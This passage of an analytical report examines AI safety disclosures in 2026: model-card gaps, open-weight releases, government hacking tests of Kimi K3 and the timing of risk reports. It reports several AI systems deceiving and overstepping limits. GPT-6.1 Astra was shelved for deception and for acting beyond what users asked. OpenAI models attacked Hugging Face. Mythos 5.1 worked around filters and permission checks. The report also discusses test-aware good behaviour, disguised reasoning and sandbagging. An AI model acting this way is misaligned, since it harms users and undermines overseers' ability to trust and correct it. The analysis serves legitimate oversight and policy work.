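| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Information security was the most common category, with at least one keyword in 288 cards, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256) and harmful bias (183).

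The number of safety keywords in a model's card depended far more on who made the model than on how often it was downloaded. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Meta's and Google's cards had many keywords, and Alibaba's Qwen cards had few. Some cards for DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models were sparse and others were detailed. Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand isn't producing better documentation.

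The absolute numbers are much less reliable because the keyword list is very loose. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts as a mention of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk. "Capabilities" also counts towards information security, and any word beginning with "environment" counts towards environmental impact. A card that mentioned a model's "coding capabilities in many environments" would count towards all three categories even if it never discussed safety. The true number of cards that discuss weapons must be well below 256, and if the researchers identified "safety-specific fields" with the same keywords, 376 is too high as well.

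Keyword counts can also miss good work, since a card that only links to a separate fifty-page safety report would score badly. They can also overrate a card full of vague warnings, a problem the researchers noticed when reading the cards. They complain that safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing a test, a failure or the conditions that caused it.

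The finding about developers and popularity is more reliable, because random counting errors would also obscure the differences between companies, and those differences are still visible. But companies often paste the same text into many model cards, so twenty similar Llama cards may reflect one decision at Meta. The sample also includes old models, such as Meta's OPT series, and predates most of the open-weight models compared below.

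Chae and colleagues raise another problem that rarely comes up with API models. Developers often train a new model on text written by an older one, and the new model may pick up the older one's habits of refusing or complying. Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, is an example. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of its training used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions synthetic data but doesn't name the models that produced it.

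### Release documents compared

Inkling's model card came out with the weights on 15 July and gives scores on two tests of how models handle harmful requests. Inkling got 98.6% on StrongREJECT, but all nine models in the table scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, so the test no longer separates them. The adversarial prompts in FORTRESS separate the models better. Inkling scored 78.0% on them, compared with 71.3% for GLM-5.2, 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for the API model Claude Fable 5.

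Thinking Machines describes its tests for weapons, hacking and loss-of-control risks in a few sentences and gives no scores. The tests included versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed. The company also admits that Inkling sometimes goes along with harmful requests framed as role-play, and it advises businesses to add their own filters. This is good advice, but it doesn't stop a dishonest business from misusing the model. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) called the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

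Thinking Machines explained more in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which it published after releasing a smaller model on 30 July, so at least 15 days after Inkling's weights went up. There it names four outside testers:

- Scale AI, for general misuse
- Handshake AI, for conversations with vulnerable users
- FAR.AI, for weapons and hacking
- Apollo Research, for scheming and sabotage.

It also says that it fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, and that these versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models give. The post contains no scores, so readers can't judge how close the results were.

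Reflection published far more numbers for Beam in November 2026. The safety chapter is about 40 pages long and covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control, hacking, prompt injection and child safety. The security companies Gray Swan and Irregular tested Beam before release. In Reflection's own conversation test, Beam turned down or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

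Yet the chapter's contents list has no section on fine-tuning Beam or removing its refusals, a strange gap for a model whose selling point is that people can alter it. On three of the four tests of biological knowledge, Reflection marks any answer that doesn't match the key as wrong and doesn't count refusals separately. If Beam refused some of the questions, its scores understate the biological knowledge available from a copy with its refusals removed.

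The *K2-Horizon* (2026) report covers a family of six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 88 sets of safety tasks, and another AI model graded 16,458 answers from each. The developers also ran K2-Horizon as an agent on 311 tasks, some harmless and others involving malicious requests or hidden instructions. These tests measure behaviour, not whether the model could help build a weapon.

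| Model | Safety results at release | Risks covered | Altered version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Yes | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement, refusals | Yes, trained to be more dangerous |
| DeepSeek V4 | None found by the index | – | – |
| Mistral Large 3 | None found by the index | – | – |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | Scores for refusals only | Weapons, hacking and loss of control described without scores | Yes, but no scores |
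| Beam (Reflection) | Yes | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of control, prompt injection, child safety | No section on it |
| K2-Horizon | Yes | Harmful requests, misuse of agents, prompt injection | None listed |

Only OpenAI's documents clearly contain everything a reader would want, and they are the oldest of the recent American ones. OpenAI had a safety framework, specialist staff and earlier tests to reuse, which a company releasing its first model does not have.

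It is less clear whether two other important models came with safety evaluations. Moonshot published a technical report along with the weights of Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, opens with the design and abilities of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December with scores for coding and office work, and emphasised speed and cost. Amazon's safety framework requires the company to assess weapons, hacking and automated AI research before each release, so it should have results for Ergo, whether or not it has published them.

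### The comparison with other open models

Thinking Machines and Reflection both justify release by marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already download. Reflection rated Beam "Limited" in all four areas. Under its framework, that rating means Beam doesn't materially favor attackers over defenders or widen the range of threats, compared with similar open-weight models.

Beam answered 48.5% of the questions correctly on a test of molecular biology. SecureBio, which developed the test, reports that a score of 33% beats the median expert biologist. In absolute terms, Beam's score might be a reason for caution, although the test covers ordinary laboratory knowledge and not weapons. In marginal terms it matters little, because people could download models that scored higher. Beam ranked eighth of 13 open models, and Kimi K3 led with 59.3%.

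This is a fairly convincing reason to release Beam, since withholding a model protects nobody if people can easily get a better one. But it would be a flawed rule for the whole industry, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten developers could each truthfully report that their model added an immaterial amount of risk, even though the ten models together added a lot.

The developer of the most capable open model also can't rely on this rule. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, so Moonshot couldn't have pointed to an equally capable model that people could already download. The developer with the strongest open model has the most need to test how dangerous its model is in absolute terms, and in 2026 that developer has often published little about this.

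To make marginal comparisons, developers have to test their rivals' models, and the results can be useful to readers. The 36.0% score for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from Inkling's card, and it tells readers something about DeepSeek V4 that the index couldn't find in DeepSeek's own documents. Reflection ran its biology tests on twelve other models, and K2-Horizon's developers tested Kimi K3 and a smaller DeepSeek model on the same safety tasks as their own model. However, competitors have an interest in the results and choose which tests to publish.

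### Tests by outsiders after release

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release. They had time to assess it before the planned weight release only because Moonshot offered it on its own servers first.

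The institutes ran two hacking tests. One, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in the software that runs web code in Chrome, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. The other simulates a company network with about 20 machines, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
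|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks where the model could run any code it liked | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not given | 1 in 10 attempts | Up to 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the best API models and ahead of GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model at hacking as of June. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks should be harder to attack.

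The institutes had to turn off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so anyone who downloaded it could probably have got similar help without altering it.

The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, not biology. The 59.3% figure in Reflection's report came out more than three months after the planned download date.

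In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026), the researcher Ajay Agarwal tested a wider range of behaviour, including honesty, persuasion and resistance to jailbreaks. The report is dated 10 August, 14 days after the date set for the download. Agarwal compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's servers, where the company's filter was on, with the published weights on another company's servers, where there was no filter. This design suits an open-weight model well, but he also had the model's reasoning on in one set-up and off in the other, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect.

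SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, tested GLM-5.2. According to ZURB, a design company that summarised the results, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish testing it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading API models in ability. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 2 December that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how models behave as agents.

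The difference in refusals is real, but it may matter less to a skilled attacker than it appears. Even if GLM-5.2 had refused every task, someone could have fine-tuned it to stop refusing. Trained refusals in a downloadable model mainly deter the many people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

### The developers' case, and the reply

A small developer can fairly argue that it can't match Anthropic's 200-page cards, because tests for weapons risks need specialists that few companies have. But the basic tests are cheap compared with training. Reflection used about 10,500 advanced chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam, while the biology benchmark that two outsiders ran on GPT-5.2 Pro cost $6,000. Grading can also be automated, as K2-Horizon's developers did for nearly 100,000 answers across their six models. A staff shortage is therefore a poor explanation for publishing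 nothing, though it can explain a thin report.

The law probably doesn't require a report in many of these cases. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six computing operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just above the European threshold for systemic risk and about a ninth of California's. Beam's initial training comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Reinforcement learning also counts and could raise Beam's total several times over, but probably not the thirtyfold needed to reach California's threshold. Chae and colleagues similarly expect California's law not to cover most open-weight models.

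Chinese developers already answer to their own regulators, but the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses severe risks from frontier models. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication, and help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangers, but the testing it would require focuses on cyberattacks. A company could complete its filing without testing whether its model helps with a pathogen.

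A better argument is that open models are behind the frontier, and the tests of Kimi K3 support it. An attacker with access to the best API models has less use for a weaker open one. But those API models come with filters, account bans and monitoring, so for many attackers the best model they can use for an attack is an open one. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. That time is more useful if the developer of an open model reports what the model can do before releasing the weights.

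The most attractive part of the case is that anyone can inspect a downloaded model, test it for as long as they like and publish without the developer's permission. Outside testers of API models have much less freedom. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. Over a year or two, an open model may well receive more independent testing than a closed one.

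The trouble is that most of this testing comes after the download opens, when even an alarming result can't recall the copies.

Developers can test a model before publishing its weights and still keep most of the benefits of openness by offering it through an API first. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, from selected users to the public with monitoring and then to a download, with the option of stopping at any stage. It did something similar with its smaller model, Inkling-Small, which it previewed on 15 July while holding back the weights until it had finished testing. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the release date as 30 July. Moonshot left a shorter gap of up to 11 days with Kimi K3, but this was long enough for two governments to run a hacking test and publish the results.

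## What difference does a report published on release day make?

A safety report published on release day gives users and critics the test results when people start relying on the model. It comes too late to prevent any harm the model did inside the company before release, and the developer may have written it in a hurry. In 2026, test results changed what developers released, but developers made the most important decisions before release day, and some of those decisions were about models that were never released to the public.

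### Why release day is a useful deadline

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies once they have been downloaded, so it has only until release day to change its mind. A report published that day gives outsiders no time to object before the downloads start. It is still useful because the developer has to finish the tests and write down its reasons while it can still decide not to release the weights. Outsiders need the report a week or two earlier to influence that decision.

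API customers also need the results on the first day. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, gives harmful answers much more often without the system prompt from Anthropic's chat site. A business that learned this a month after launch might have run the model without safety instructions until then. Most governments also have to wait for the public report, although the British and American institutes often test models before release.

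A fixed date also makes a missing report easy to notice. Critics could complain about the lack of a report for Grok 4 within days because the model's launch date was public. The deadline is less clear for periodic reports. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so critics couldn't fairly call one late until six months after the previous one.

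### Models that do their work before release, or without one

A new model may write code and run experiments inside the company for weeks before launch. During that time, someone could steal it, or it could do damage, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Some models are never released. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release. It appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's best Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If Anthropic had published safety information only when it released models, the public might never have heard of Model 2.

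Outsiders can also report on internal use. In a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluator METR studied the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. The pilot didn't depend on any of the companies launching anything.

### Should a report be a condition of release?

There is a good argument for separating safety reports from releases altogether. Developers are usually rushing to launch, and launches are already complicated. If a company can't release a model until its report is finished, managers will press staff to finish it, even if the quality suffers. Safety researchers then spend time meeting the deadline when they could be doing more useful work. Requiring a report at release may also lead people to think that the danger starts then, and so to pay less attention to internal use. And if each public release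 brings extra duties, companies have one more reason to keep their strongest models to themselves.

A report every three months, or within a month of each release, would be better than requiring a public report before internal use. That requirement would make the rush worse, because companies start using new versions internally all the time, and they would fight any rule that made them describe unreleased products to competitors. The regular report would also cover any internal model that was well ahead of the public ones and had been in use for longer than some set period. The company could wait a few months before publishing the sensitive parts.

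This schedule uses results from an older model as evidence about a newer one. That is fine if progress is slow and steady, and if safeguards are strong enough for whatever the company might train in the next six months or so. If progress doubles in speed, models reach the capabilities expected in six months after only three, and a quarterly report is out of date almost as soon as it appears.

The reports show some signs of the rush. Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 for lack of time, and OpenAI had to correct health scores in the GPT-6 Astra card after a misconfigured test. Anthropic avoided the problem with its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it said would follow "shortly after the launch". METR then reviewed a version it received on 3 March 2026, 26 days after the model's release. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence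 generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. An outside group probably could not have reviewed such a report during launch week.

But a quarterly duty gives up a lot of leverage. A company badly wants to launch, so it has to take "no report, no launch" seriously, whereas a late quarterly report holds up nothing the company wants. For open-weight models, a later report is no substitute at all for one on release day. The rush is a real problem, but it doesn't justify dropping the deadline, because developers can be asked for less on the day. The developer has presumably already run the tests it used to approve the release, so it can publish those scores, the version it tested and its reasons on release day, and the long analysis later.

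### Have test results changed decisions?

The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had been calling the model state-of-the-art in software engineering, science and several other fields, so it gave up something valuable.

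No government request appears in that account. The test results look like the main reason for shelving the model, though other motives may have contributed. The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed OpenAI two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want to look careful, though it would also want a new product to show investors. Shelving the model was also a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks and GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later.

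The public learned all this from the press. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Jain's statement gives no limit for acceptable deception, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. Release-day reporting is biased toward models that passed, because a model that never launches needs no release-day report.

OpenAI's tests had already slowed the release of its previous model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Hugging Face attack had also led OpenAI to pause some of its frontier training for two weeks. The company held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of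 them on 28 August. It made all these decisions before publishing the Astra card on 3 September, so the card could only explain them afterwards.

GPT-5.6 Sol was different because the US government had asked for the limited preview in June, and OpenAI planned a general release within weeks. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got access, all with government approval, and that OpenAI said it didn't want this to become normal. The Next Web (2026) called it the first frontier launch by an American company under a government-managed access list. The public got the model on 9 July, after the Trump administration approved a broad release.

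OpenAI's own tests therefore don't seem to have caused the restriction. The government's tests may have, since Quartz (2026) reported that federal agencies were evaluating the model during those weeks. OpenAI also kept testing during the preview, and by July it had stronger safeguards against hacking. An accidental benefit of the delay was that anyone could read the preview card for thirteen days before the general public could use the model, which no developer's normal practice allows.

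Anthropic's motives for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 are harder to separate. The company published a system card but gave the model only to selected organisations, most likely because of its hacking ability. A later checkpoint set a record in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, and Anthropic still restricts access to newer Mythos models. Both facts are consistent with a decision based on test results. But a limited launch also saves computing power and makes a product seem special, and strong hacking results don't rule out either motive. There is less reason to suspect that the government prompted the restriction, because the executive order that set up voluntary government review of new models came later, in June.

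### Did Anthropic's August conclusion hold up?

A decision based on tests depends on how well the developer interprets them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold at that factor. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

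METR had access to a private version of the report, in which Anthropic expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

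So the public wording understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for acceleration, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had seen from current ones.

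It would be unfair to call the August sentence false, because 1.97 is less than 2 and METR's measurement shows how uncertain any such figure is. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. With that much uncertainty, though, Anthropic had no good basis for telling the public which side of two the figure was on, and it gave the honest answer only in the private version.

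The choice of what to measure matters even more. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Cotra shows how this could fit with models improving only twice as fast. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the labour speedup has to be the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. A company could truthfully publish either "12 times" or "2 times", and readers would get very different impressions.

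A reader who followed only released models would have had trouble seeing any of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by one big jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models weakens that explanation and raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

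METR had already criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it's also difficult to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys.

How much a reviewer can find depends heavily on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review, METR also had extensive internal data. A reader with only the public report could not have discovered that Anthropic's private estimate was less confident, and even METR's correction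 took 83 days to reach the public.

### When a model recognises the test

Apollo worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might behave well because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as an invented company, a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat or a task that nobody would really set.

A misbehaviour rate means little without an estimate of how often the model recognised that it was being tested. If a model recognises half of its test runs and never misbehaves in those, its misbehaviour rate in the other half is double the published rate. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra tried to get around a barrier in 19% of runs of one office test. Under that assumption, the rate in the runs it didn't recognise would be 38%, or 76% if it recognised three quarters of them. These figures are illustrations,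 and there is no particular reason to think that Astra behaved this way.

The usual way to get such an estimate is to read the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. This gives a minimum, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. It could also learn to disguise its reasoning. OpenAI measures a related ability, how well a model can control what appears in its chain of thought, and regards a low score as reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.3% with 5,000 tokens of reasoning, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The score is still very low, so reading the chain of thought is probably still worthwhile, but the threefold rise in one generation is a concern.

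Developers can also watch the model in ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise. Anthropic did this when it counted how often Mythos 5.1 worked around filters or permission checks while working for Anthropic staff. These records build up after launch, sometimes from millions of conversations, so they fit better in a later report than in one due on release day. Tests of dangerous knowledge have a slightly different weakness, since a model could deliberately give wrong answers to appear less capable.

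### Three ways to schedule reports

Developers could publish a report with every release, a periodic report on the whole company, or both. They would have handled the events of 2026 differently under each option.

| Problem | Report at each release | Report every three to six months | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model could help build a weapon | Caught before download, if the tests are good | Probably too late | Caught before download, if the tests are good |
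| A strong model stays inside the company, like Model 2 | Missed | Caught, perhaps months late | Caught, perhaps months late |
| A much stronger model appears between periodic reports, like Mythos Preview | Caught | Missed until the next report | Caught |
| A safeguard fails across the company | Usually missed | Caught, if the company has noticed | Caught, if the company has noticed |
| AI speeds up the company's research | Seen only in part | Caught, if the company is frank | Caught, if the company is frank |
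| The developer publishes nothing | Obvious on launch day | Obvious after six months | Obvious on launch day |
| The model behaves well only in tests | Usually missed | Possibly caught in records of ordinary use | Possibly caught in records of ordinary use |

Anthropic's August report describes a failed safeguard. Filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not been running on contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic released several models during those eleven months. System cards report tests of whether a filter catches dangerous requests, and those tests can't reveal that the company forgot to turn the filter on somewhere. A periodic report can cover failures like this because it isn't limited to one release. Anthropic's February report, for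 example, has sections on monitoring its own staff's coding agents and protecting the model weights. But that report also came out while the contractor filters were still off, and a company can't disclose a failure until somebody finds it.

Mowshowitz, who reads nearly all of these documents, at first doubted that periodic reports were worthwhile but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information "that it did not have to disclose". Almost everything in the 186-page report was new to him.

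Periodic reports go out of date quickly. The August report covered the period up to 15 July and appeared a month later. In between, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5. The February report covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so by April readers needed the system card for Mythos Preview to learn about Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

Developers can publish both a release report and a periodic risk report without writing everything twice. The release report could be fairly short, with the new scores, the version and safeguards tested, the reasons for release, and a statement of whether the latest risk report still holds. If the new model is too capable for that risk report to cover, the developer should update it before the launch. The periodic report would cover internal models, shelved models, security, failed safeguards and the pace of research. Large developers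 already have to summarise their internal risks for California officials, so they have done much of this work.

Two reports from the same company can still use the same flattering wording, and METR caught this problem in August only because it had seen the private draft. Giving an outside reader access to private drafts would add more than publishing a third report. A small company that releases open weights and has few internal models can reasonably skip the periodic report and focus on the release-day one. For Anthropic or OpenAI, whose strongest models may be used internally for months before anyone outside hears of them, the periodic report is probably more important than the release-day one.
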